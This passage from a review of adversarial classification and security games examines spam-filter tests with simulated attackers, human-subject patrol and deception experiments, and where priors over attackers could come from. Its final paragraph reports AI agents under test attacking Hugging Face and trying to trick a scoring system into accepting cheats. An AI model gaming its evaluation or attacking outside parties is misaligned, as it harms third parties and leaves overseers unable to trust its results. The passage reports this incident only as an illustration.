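An attacker can gain more without the defender losing more. If the bank in the card example learns from past costs, spenders can make just under 60% of their payments large and the rest medium, and testers can make just under 70% of theirs small and the rest medium. The bank then learns that flagging costs more than it saves, and stops flagging. Spenders gain about €280 per attack instead of €100, and testers about €68 instead of €40. The bank still pays about €174 per attack, the same as at equilibrium, because it saves as much on false alarms as it loses to the additional fraud. As long as the bank's estimate of the mix of thieves is right, low ordinary regret keeps its average cost near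 or below that figure whatever the thieves do. This protection depends on the bank's and the thieves' payoffs being nearly opposite in that game.

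## Tests on spam and fraud data with simulated attackers

The people who wrote archived spam never faced the filter under test, so researchers edit the messages as a sender with a particular cost function would. The result depends on how closely this simulated sender resembles the one the filter was designed for, and in most of the tests below the two are nearly identical. The email tests date from 2013 to 2021 and use simple filters, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current products perform.

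### Bayesian regression on email

In 2013, Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian equilibrium with the Nash equilibrium, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. According to a project summary from DFG, the German research funding agency, spam filters based on game theory stay accurate for longer than filters that ignore the adversary. That claim covers games with both known and unknown costs, so it doesn't show how much a prior helps. The methods were not yet practical for large data sets, according to the same summary.

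Guo and colleagues used a similar set-up on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described mainly by how often certain words and characters occur. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 500 emails at random for training and another 500 for testing. They compared four filters:

- ridge regression, which ignores attackers
- the Nash equilibrium for an attacker whose private weights equal the prior's mean
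- the Bayesian equilibrium, approximated with the fixed-point method of Großhans and colleagues
- their own method, which solves equation 9.

Guo and colleagues used a Gaussian, gamma or lognormal prior over the attacker's private weights. They varied one of the prior's two parameters at a time and kept the other at 1. They then drew 500 samples of the weights from the prior and used them to edit the test emails.

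The paper's own method had the lowest root mean squared error, measured against targets of 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Ridge regression and the Nash filter did fairly well when the prior's variance was small, but much worse when it was large. About 39% of Spambase is spam, so a filter that scored every email 0.39 would have an error of 0.49. This error doesn't measure how much spam gets through, because that also depends on where the provider sets the threshold.

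The effect of variance is hard to separate from the effect of stronger attackers. In a lognormal prior, the mean rises with the spread. If the underlying normal distribution has a mean of 1, raising its standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the average private weight from 4.5 to 20. In a gamma prior, a larger shape or scale raises both the mean and the variance. Only the Gaussian prior lets the variance change alone, but it allows negative weights. With a mean of 1, about 16% of the weights are negative when the standard deviation is 1, and about 37% when it is 3. An attacker with a negative weight wants the prediction to be as far as possible from his own target. If the weight is negative enough, his cost function has no minimum and the formula for his best edit no longer applies. Guo and colleagues don't mention cutting the distribution off at zero.

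The comparison between the two Bayesian methods is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues tuned their method over several learning rates and batch sizes, while the fixed-point method got only the 20 approximate updates described earlier. Some of the difference may therefore come from better optimisation.

It may also depend on which filter the attackers expected, as it did in the one-message game. The edits came from an equilibrium computed on the test emails, but it is unclear from the description whether all four filters faced the same edits.

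### A prior that is always right

A more basic limitation is that the test costs came from the same prior that the learner had. The experiment therefore measures the value of a correct prior and can't measure the harm of a wrong one. The Nash filter also had correct information, namely the prior's true mean.

The one-message game shows how much this leaves out. Suppose some senders are determined (c = 4) and the rest never edit. The learner assumes a certain share of determined senders and commits to the weight with the lowest expected cost under that assumption. The senders see her weight and respond. Her expected cost then depends on both the assumed share and the true one:

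| Learner's assumption | Weight | Cost if 10% are determined | Cost if 50% are | Cost if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% are determined | 0.89 | 0.152 | 0.395 | 0.637 |
| 50% are determined | 0.76 | 0.170 | 0.383 | 0.597 |
| 90% are determined | 0.50 | 0.306 | 0.431 | 0.556 |
| None (ridge regression) | 0.91 | 0.152 | 0.398 | 0.644 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.45 | 0.350 | 0.454 | 0.559 |

A test with a matched prior covers only the three cases where the assumed share of determined senders is correct, with losses of 0.152, 0.383 and 0.556. In those cases, the Bayesian learner does at least as well as ridge regression, and its advantage grows with that share. Only sampling error or poor optimisation could make it do worse in such a test.

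The results are less favorable in the other cells, where the learner's prior is wrong. A learner who assumes that 90% of senders are determined when only 10% are has a cost of 0.306, twice that of ridge regression. With the opposite mistake, her cost is 0.637, slightly lower than that of ridge regression. In this game, overestimating the attacker is therefore the error that makes using a prior worse than ridge regression, and tests in which the prior is correct can't reveal it.

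The credit-card illustration by Roussillon and Loiseau has the same limitation, since the simulated thief had exactly the payoffs that the detector assumed.

### Forecasting added words

Naveiro and colleagues tested their spam filter on Spambase too, but recorded only whether each of 54 words was present. They trained on 75% of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The baseline was naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats each word as separate evidence. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message and knew how likely the filter was to block the altered message.

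The table combines their results with those that Rios Insua and colleagues give for naive Bayes on unedited mail. Every mistake counts equally.

| Filter | Spam in the test | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | unedited | 88.6% | 19% | about 7% |
| Naive Bayes | edited | 76.1% | 50% | about 7% |
| Forecast of the spammer's edits | edited | 91.9% | 18% | 2% |

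(Both papers print the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocked as 0.680. That would keep its accuracy below 59%, so the correct figure is probably 0.068.)

Surprisingly, the new filter did better on edited mail than naive Bayes did on unedited mail. Most of the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the simulated spammer loses so little by adding a word that he almost always does it. A message that looks like unedited spam is therefore more likely to be legitimate, and the filter lets more of these messages through.

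That inference is only as reliable as the forecast. A spammer who often sent his messages unedited would benefit from a filter built on the assumption that he would edit them, as in the earlier "pills" example.

The main runs also favoured the filter more than a matched prior would, because the simulated spammer's gain, editing cost and attitude to risk were all exactly at the centre of the distributions that the defender assumed. The filter's accuracy fell when the defender allowed for more uncertainty about the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked. This is expected when her best guess is exactly right, because allowing for error then has no benefit, and an overconfident defender does better.

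Naveiro and colleagues also tested the faster version of their filter, with half-size samples, on three email collections against attacks that could add two words.

| Collection | Naive Bayes: accuracy | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Forecast: accuracy | Forecast: spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 60% | 90.4% | 19% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 31% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 6% |

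In two of the collections, naive Bayes missed every spam message. The published error rates imply that spam made up about 26% of the Enron-Spam test emails and 17% of the Ling-Spam ones. Accuracy with no filter would therefore have been about 74% and 83%, which is higher than naive Bayes achieved under attack. The forecasting filter improved on having no filter by about 8 points on Enron-Spam and 13 on Ling-Spam, much less than its lead over naive Bayes.

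### When the spammer's beliefs differ from the forecast

In one set of runs, Naveiro and colleagues specified the simulated spammer separately from the one the defender assumed. They varied the spammer's belief about his chance of being blocked and, separately, the defender's uncertainty about that belief. They compared their filter with a game-theoretic version that treated the defender's best guess as certain.

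When the spammer's true belief stayed close to the defender's guess, the two filters performed about equally well if she assumed little uncertainty. If she assumed a lot, the forecasting filter did worse than the game-theoretic one. When the true belief varied widely, the game-theoretic filter did worse than before and the forecasting filter held up better. The forecasting filter's accuracy stayed above 89% in every combination.

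In the main runs, the spammer's beliefs followed the same kind of distribution that the defender assumed. Naveiro and colleagues recognised that this might be unfair, so they repeated the test with uniformly distributed errors, and accuracy stayed above 87%. The repeat is better evidence than the main runs because in the repeat the defender could be wrong about how much the spammer's beliefs varied.

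However, the errors were still centred on her guess, so they tended to cancel out over many messages, which a systematic error would not do. In the "pills" example, suppose every spammer's estimate of the probability of being blocked after adding "meeting" is 0.25 higher than in the table of draws. Then only one draw in five favours adding it, compared with the three in five that the defender forecast. Her filter blocks messages with "pills" whether or not they also contain "meeting", and makes 66 errors per 1,000 messages, all of them blocked legitimate messages. If she knew about the shift, she would let messages with both words through and make 40 errors.

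The runs also changed only one of the unknowns. The spammer's gain and editing cost stayed at their assumed means, and he never used a kind of edit that the defender hadn't considered. Gallego and colleagues varied none of these unknowns in their malware test. In Arce and colleagues' more recent test on handwritten digits, some defences faced a stronger attack than they had trained on, but only the method of attack differed.

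### Choosing among several classifiers

A learner can keep several filters and choose between them instead of adjusting one. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, tested this with neural networks that labeled Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The attacker replaced up to three characters in a review to change its label, and his type was the number he replaced, with zero for a clean review.

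The learner had three versions of the network. One had trained only on clean reviews, and the other two had each trained on another 200,000 reviews in which an attacker had replaced one or two characters. The learner had no information about how common each type of review was, so it updated an estimate over repeated practice games against a simulated attacker and used that estimate to choose a version. In the main test, 98% of the reviews were of a single type.

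| Main type of review | Trained on clean reviews only | Extra training, one character | Extra training, two characters | Learner's choice among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| One character replaced | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Two characters replaced | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Three characters replaced | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

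(The last column gives results for one of two selection rules, which performed similarly.)

Always using the version with extra training on two-character attacks would have been more accurate in every row than choosing among the versions. It was no worse on clean reviews than the ordinary network, so the learner had little reason, on accuracy alone, to use any other version. Dasgupta and colleagues report that choosing gave the learner a higher overall payoff, but this result depends on their assumption that the less hardened versions cost less to use. They list the experiment's other settings but not these costs, so a reader can't tell how large the difference must be to make up for the lost accuracy.

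After about six practice games, the learner's estimate came within 5% of the true odds, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. But she knew every possible attack strength, and the simulated attacker drew from the odds she was trying to learn. The result shows that she can recover the odds from an accurate simulation. A real learner would have to build that simulation without knowing the odds, so practice games against it would only teach her the odds she had assumed.

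### Varying the true and assumed priors separately

To measure the harm of a wrong prior, researchers would have to fill in the whole table for the one-message game using real emails. They could combine five medians with three spreads to get 15 lognormal priors, and use each one both as the learner's assumption and as the source of the attackers' true costs, which gives 225 combinations. With ten random splits of the data, they would need only 150 Bayesian filters, because a filter depends on the assumed prior and not on the true one. They would then edit the test emails under each true prior and measure every filter's cost.

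In each combination, the value of a correct prior is ridge regression's loss minus the loss of the filter with the correct prior. The harm of a wrong prior is the loss of the filter with the assumed prior minus its loss with the correct one. In the one-message game, if half of the senders are determined, a correct prior lowers the loss by 0.015 compared with ridge regression. Assuming that 90% are determined raises the loss by 0.048 compared with the correct prior, more than three times as much. The same calculation on real emails would show how accurate a prior has to be before it is worth using. Adding a worst-case filter would show when the learner should ignore her prior.

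Researchers also need to set the order of moves carefully. If attackers can see the filter, they should respond to the one being tested. If they can't, the researchers have to specify which filter the attackers expect, and should use the same expectation for every filter they compare. Otherwise, a difference between two filters' results could be due only to different attacks.

Some of the true attackers should also lie outside the family of priors that the learner considers. They could want a different prediction from the one the learner expects, or be able to change only some features of a message. One could also be a spammer who sends the same message to several providers and can't tailor it to any one filter. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) notes that earlier work on attacks against regression considered a single learner and a single attacker.

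Rahman and colleagues used part of this design by varying the attacker's rationality and the defender's guess about it independently. An equivalent test for spam would need no new theory, since Guo and colleagues' method already works with any prior that a computer can sample from.

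## Evidence from human attackers and deployed systems

In the security games below, people play the attacker, but researchers set the attacker's payoffs and used them to compute the defences. These experiments therefore test the defender's model of how the attacker makes decisions, but not the defender's prior over the attacker's goals.

### Students as attackers

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA, the method that accounts for attackers who make nearly optimal choices, in a game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and subjects picked one door to rob. They won 1 to 10 points if the door was unguarded and lost 1 to 10 if it was guarded. In the main experiment, engineering students started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and took home $13.09 on average. Including follow-up tests, 218 people played 2,960 games. Depending on the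 game, they knew nothing about the pirates' habits, watched them for five or 20 rounds, or saw the exact probabilities.

DOBSS, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, did badly against these students. In the first set of payoffs, with the exact probabilities on display, its defence gave the pirates an average of −2.19 points, compared with −0.33 for one version of COBRA. (The paper calls this a 663% degradation, but that is the ratio of the two losses. The increase is 564%.)

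That version gives a weight of 0.37 to people's tendency to assume equal protection, however much they have seen. With three pirates for eight doors, equal protection means each door is guarded 37.5% of the time. A student who reads that a pirate guards some door 60% of the time would then act as if the figure were 0.37 × 37.5% + 0.63 × 60% ≈ 52%. Pita and colleagues expected this version to do poorly against well-informed subjects, who have no reason to guess, but in the first two sets of payoffs it beat every other defence they tried.

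Pita and colleagues designed three of their four sets of payoffs to be hard on DOBSS, by making sure that small departures from the attacker's best response could hurt the defender badly. In the one of those three where such departures hurt least, the standard version of COBRA failed to beat DOBSS once subjects had watched 20 rounds or knew the probabilities. The fourth set was zero-sum, so an attacker's mistakes could only help the defender, and allowing for nearly optimal choices didn't change her defence.

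### Robust and behavioural defences

A defender who expects an attacker to make mistakes can either limit the damage they do or try to predict them. In a 2012 experiment, Pita and colleagues compared MATCH, which ties the defender's loss to the attacker's, with a defence that assumes a quantal response. The 363 players, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played 8,823 games with eight gates and three guards. They saw both sides' payoffs and the probability of a guard at each gate, and earned $1.50 plus 15 cents for each point in a sample of their games.

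MATCH did significantly better in 42 of 100 new games and significantly worse in six. It also won two of four older games, for a total of 44 of 104, although the paper's summary says 42. The quantal formula described the players poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 games, and the defence based on it won only three of the other 17.

The rationality parameter λ, which Pita and colleagues had fixed at 0.75, may have been part of the problem. They re-estimated it separately for 15 games, got values from 0.01 to 1.39, and had 41 more people play against both defences. MATCH won eight games and lost none. But all 15 games came from the 42 that MATCH had already won, so this doesn't show how refitting λ would affect the results across the full set.

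A year later, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the result by changing what the attacker is assumed to care about. They replaced a target's expected payoff with the score

−9.85x + 0.37R + 0.15P

where x is the probability that a guard is there, R is the attacker's reward and P is his penalty, a negative number. The quantal formula then turns the scores into probabilities, with λ set to 1. They estimated the three weights from the choices of 33 people in ten games. The new model's predictions fitted 51% of 100 other games, compared with 8% for the ordinary quantal formula.

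The two models can make different predictions about which target people prefer. Suppose target A has a reward of 10, a penalty of −2 and a guard 60% of the time, while target B has a reward of 4, a penalty of −6 and a guard 20% of the time. The expected payoffs are 2.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so the ordinary formula, with λ = 0.76, predicts that people choose A 1.8 times as often as B. The new formula gives A a score of −2.51 and B a score of −1.39, so it predicts that people choose B three times as often as A.

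In the new experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows the number of games in which one defence did significantly better than the other, first for the ordinary quantal formula and then for the new one.

| Comparison | Attackers | Games | Robust defence better | No clear difference | Behavioural defence better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH and ordinary quantal | online workers | 100 | 42 | 52 | 6 |
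| MATCH and new formula | online workers | 22 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Improved MATCH and new formula | online workers | 22 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| MATCH and new formula | intelligence experts | 22 | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| MATCH and new formula, 24 targets | online workers | 22 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| The same with refitted weights | online workers | 22 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The improved version of MATCH in the third row measures the attacker's loss with the new score and uses the new model to set the level of protection. It performed almost as well as the behavioural defence. So most of the advantage in the second row seems to come from a better description of what attracts human attackers, which a robust method can also use.

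The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. The new defence beat DOBSS in all 22 games against them, significantly in 19. Its lead over MATCH, six games to three, is much weaker evidence, especially since about one of 22 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

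These counts overstate how often the choice of method matters. Nguyen and colleagues picked games in which the competing defences differed a lot, because they could learn little from games with nearly identical defences. Both teams also discarded online players who failed to pick an obviously best target in two trial games, which removed the most careless attackers.

### Mistakes that look like different payoffs

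The new score can be rewritten as an expected payoff. Let R′ = 0.37R + 0.15P. Then

R′ − 9.85x = (1 − x) · R′ + x · (R′ − 9.85)

The right-hand side is the expected payoff of someone who gets R′ from an unguarded target and 9.85 less from a guarded one. The players therefore chose as if getting caught reduced their payoff by the same amount at every target, although the experimenters had set a different penalty for each. A defender who saw only their choices could conclude that they had unusual goals, and she would predict them well despite being wrong about their actual payoffs.

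Researchers also can't tell from choices alone how much people care and how carefully they choose, because λ only multiplies the three weights. When Nguyen and colleagues refitted the model to the experts, all three weights grew in magnitude, to −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35. The experts may have valued points more, made fewer mistakes, or both.

These two problems matter only when the defender changes something and has to predict attacks under conditions unlike those in her data. If her company doubles the value of the files on one server, for example, she needs to know whether intruders respond to value or mostly to the chance of getting caught.

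Even a good prediction may not lead to a good defence. The predictions that matter most to a defender concern defences she might adopt, and her records may contain few attacks under similar defences. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) studies this gap between prediction and defence and tests its methods on data from a national park in Uganda, so its evidence is not limited to paid volunteers.

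*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) presents a way to train the attacker model to maximize the defender's payoff instead of its own accuracy. On the choices recorded by Nguyen and colleagues, this raised the defender's payoff by up to 33% in games with eight targets, but it didn't help when there were fewer than ten games to learn from. The researchers scored the defences against target values fitted to the recorded choices, not against new players. They also note that people's choices may depend on things the model leaves out, such as where a target appears on the screen.

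### Professional intruders and decoys

In the guards-and-gates games, the attacker makes one choice and sees the odds. Real intruders explore a network for hours without knowing their options or the odds. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment closer to a real intrusion, with more than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their networks by attacking them.

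Each participant attacked a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For half of the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost like real machines but resisted every attempt to break in. Separately, they varied whether participants read the sentence "There may be deception on the network." This made four groups: decoys with and without the warning, and no decoys with and without it. (One passage in the published analysis gives the warning to everyone who faced decoys, which contradicts the rest of the design.)

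Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the 139 participants. The attackers who had both decoys and a warning behaved most differently from those who had neither. In a later summary of this and related experiments, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) writes that deception slowed and confused experienced red-teamers.

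The result suggests that decoys can still work after attackers hear about them. Some earlier researchers expected decoys to work best when kept secret, while others expected an attacker who knows about decoys to suspect traps everywhere, even in harmless faults. The signalling models allow for either outcome, since a warning can deter an attacker from real machines but also makes him avoid the decoys.

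It is harder to say whether the red-teamers departed from an equilibrium, because the experiment doesn't define one. The warning didn't include the number of decoys, so two participants who read it could reasonably have held very different beliefs. Nobody assigned a gain to breaking into a real machine or a loss to attacking a decoy. Participants were told only to collect as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations. Deception may not explain all of the effect, because 50 extra machines also make a network slower to scan.

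### Warnings that are sometimes false

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) describes an insider-attack game with an equilibrium that can be compared with people's choices. The player is an employee who wants to steal data from one of six computers, while two security analysts monitor one computer each. The player sees each computer's reward, penalty and probability of being monitored. After picking one, the player may get a warning that an analyst is watching it, and can then go ahead or withdraw for zero points. Each player takes 25 turns in each of four rounds, with new computers every round.

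The warning always appears when an analyst is watching, and sometimes when nobody is. One computer in the game has a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a 36% chance of being monitored. The defender sends a false warning in another 36% of cases, so a warning appears 72% of the time, and half of the warnings are true. An attacker who continues after a warning expects to gain ½ × 5 − ½ × 5 = 0, the same as from withdrawing. Without a warning, the attacker knows that nobody is watching and gains 5 by attacking.

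An attacker who withdraws at every warning gets 0.28 × 5 = 1.4 on average. He would get the same by always attacking in a game without warnings, since 0.64 × 5 − 0.36 × 5 = 1.4. The warnings therefore don't lower his average payoff, but in theory they stop 72% of his attacks on this computer. Across all the computers, warnings appear about two-thirds of the time, so the predicted attack rate is one-third.

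Cranford and colleagues found that people attacked less often with these warnings, but the warnings protected less than the theory predicted. Gonzalez writes in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* that the players attacked far more often than perfectly rational attackers would.

That prediction is fragile because the attacker is indifferent after every warning, and the theory assumes that he breaks ties in the defender's favour (the strong Stackelberg convention). If he tossed a coin after each warning instead of always withdrawing, he would attack in 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3 of cases, twice the predicted rate, and his average score would be the same. A high attack rate therefore means that the defence failed, but it is only weak evidence that attackers are irrational.

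The defender could make withdrawing strictly better for the attacker by giving fewer false warnings. If she cut them from 36% of cases to 20% for the computer above, attacking after a warning would have an expected payoff of about −1.4. But warnings would then appear in only 56% of cases, and even an attacker who obeyed all of them would attack in the other 44%.

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' choices with a model in which people judge each warning by their memories of similar ones. Someone who gains by ignoring a few false warnings early on remembers this and becomes more willing to ignore the next. The model accurately reproduced the human decisions. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) later designed a warning scheme, Confusion Signaling, to allow for uncertainty in how people process such information, and tested it on simulated and human attackers.

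Few studies have tested the behavioural models in network defence. Rahman and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had evaluated quantal response in cyber-physical deception, which combines decoys on a network with physical ones. Their study partly fills that gap, but with simulated attackers.

### Airports and harbours

Security agencies adopted some of these methods before researchers had settled which works best against people. ARMOR has used DOBSS, which can handle several attacker types, to schedule security staff at Los Angeles airport since August 2007. The US Federal Air Marshals adopted a system based on Stackelberg games in October 2009. PROTECT, which randomises US Coast Guard patrols, models attackers with quantal response instead of assuming they are perfectly rational. According to An and Tambe (2012), it started in the port of Boston in April 2011 and then spread to New York.

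An and Tambe call such deployments initial successes. Adoption is one kind of success, since it shows that agencies can supply the inputs and work with the schedules. Researchers have measured in detail how the algorithms perform in laboratory versions of the problem, and in the pirate game the algorithm behind ARMOR often lost to COBRA. Neither adoption nor these laboratory results establish whether the real schedules prevent attacks.

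We can't tell whether a patrol schedule works from the absence of attacks, because serious attacks on any one airport or harbour are rare anyway. Suppose a port would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a new patrol schedule halves that rate. The chance of no attacks in five years is 78% without the schedule and 88% with it, which is only 1.13 times as high. For that ratio to reach 20, the port would have to go about 120 years without an attack.

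Even a longer record would be ambiguous, because other security measures change over the same period and attackers who avoid one port may go to another. A single attack doesn't prove that a randomised schedule was bad either, since any schedule that can't cover every target leaves some chance that an attacker finds no guard.

Frequent offences are a better test. An and Tambe mention TRUSTS, a system for scheduling ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, which the county sheriff's department was testing at the time. Passengers evade fares every day, so an operator could assign the new schedule to randomly chosen days and compare evasion rates within weeks. Inspectors would have to measure evasion in the same way under both schedules, or a schedule that caught more evaders would appear to cause more evasion. Email providers are in an even better position because they see millions of messages,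 although senders who attack many accounts can use what they learn from one filter against the other.

### Where a prior could come from

A prior over attackers must specify what each type wants and how common it is. Defenders could look for evidence of both in honeypot logs, studies of criminal revenue and incident reports, but these sources differ greatly in how well they reveal attackers' goals.

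Honeypot logs record many actions by real attackers, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues point out that these attackers are unknown people on the internet and that researchers can't control what else affects them. The type of honeypot also limits what the log can show about attackers' goals. The decoys in the Tularosa study never let anyone in, so they could record which machines an intruder tried but not what he would have taken. A honeypot that lets an intruder in, where he has to choose among customer records, source code and computing power, reveals more about his goals.

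An attacker's action usually gives only a bound on a payoff. For example, suppose an email provider can scan either attachments or links. If malware senders use attachments while she checks them 70% of the time, a missed attachment must be worth at least 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much to them as a missed link. If they switch to links when she raises the rate to 78%, it is worth at most 0.78/0.22 ≈ 3.5 times as much. She learns the upper limit only because she changed her defence. Both limits also assume that the senders know her checking rate and respond optimally, and the laboratory experiments give her reason to doubt this.

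Honeypot logs are a poor guide to how common each type of attacker is, because one automated scanner can leave thousands of entries while a careful intruder who recognises the honeypot leaves none. A defender who counts entries will overweight careless attackers and underweight those who are hardest to stop.

Studies of spam or fraud revenue come closer to measuring attackers' goals, at least for criminals who want money. If a campaign sends a million messages, 1% of them get through, and the campaign earns $100, each delivered message is worth one cent on average. The spam filter of Naveiro and colleagues needs this kind of number, but it also needs the cost of editing a message, which can't be worked out from revenue. The average can mislead too, because a few buyers may account for most of the income. Revenue studies also don't measure the goals of a sender who wants to spy on one person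 or embarrass a company.

Incident reports cover such cases, and investigators can sometimes support a motive with seized messages or a confession. These reports are the most useful of the three sources for finding attacker types that nobody had listed. They are weak evidence of how likely each type is, because victims don't detect every attack or publish every one they detect, and because investigators who have only the traces of an intrusion must infer its purpose, much as readers of honeypot logs do.

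In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which describes sustained efforts to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats. A company whose prior covered only thieves, spies and vandals would have assigned zero probability to an attacker with that apparent aim.
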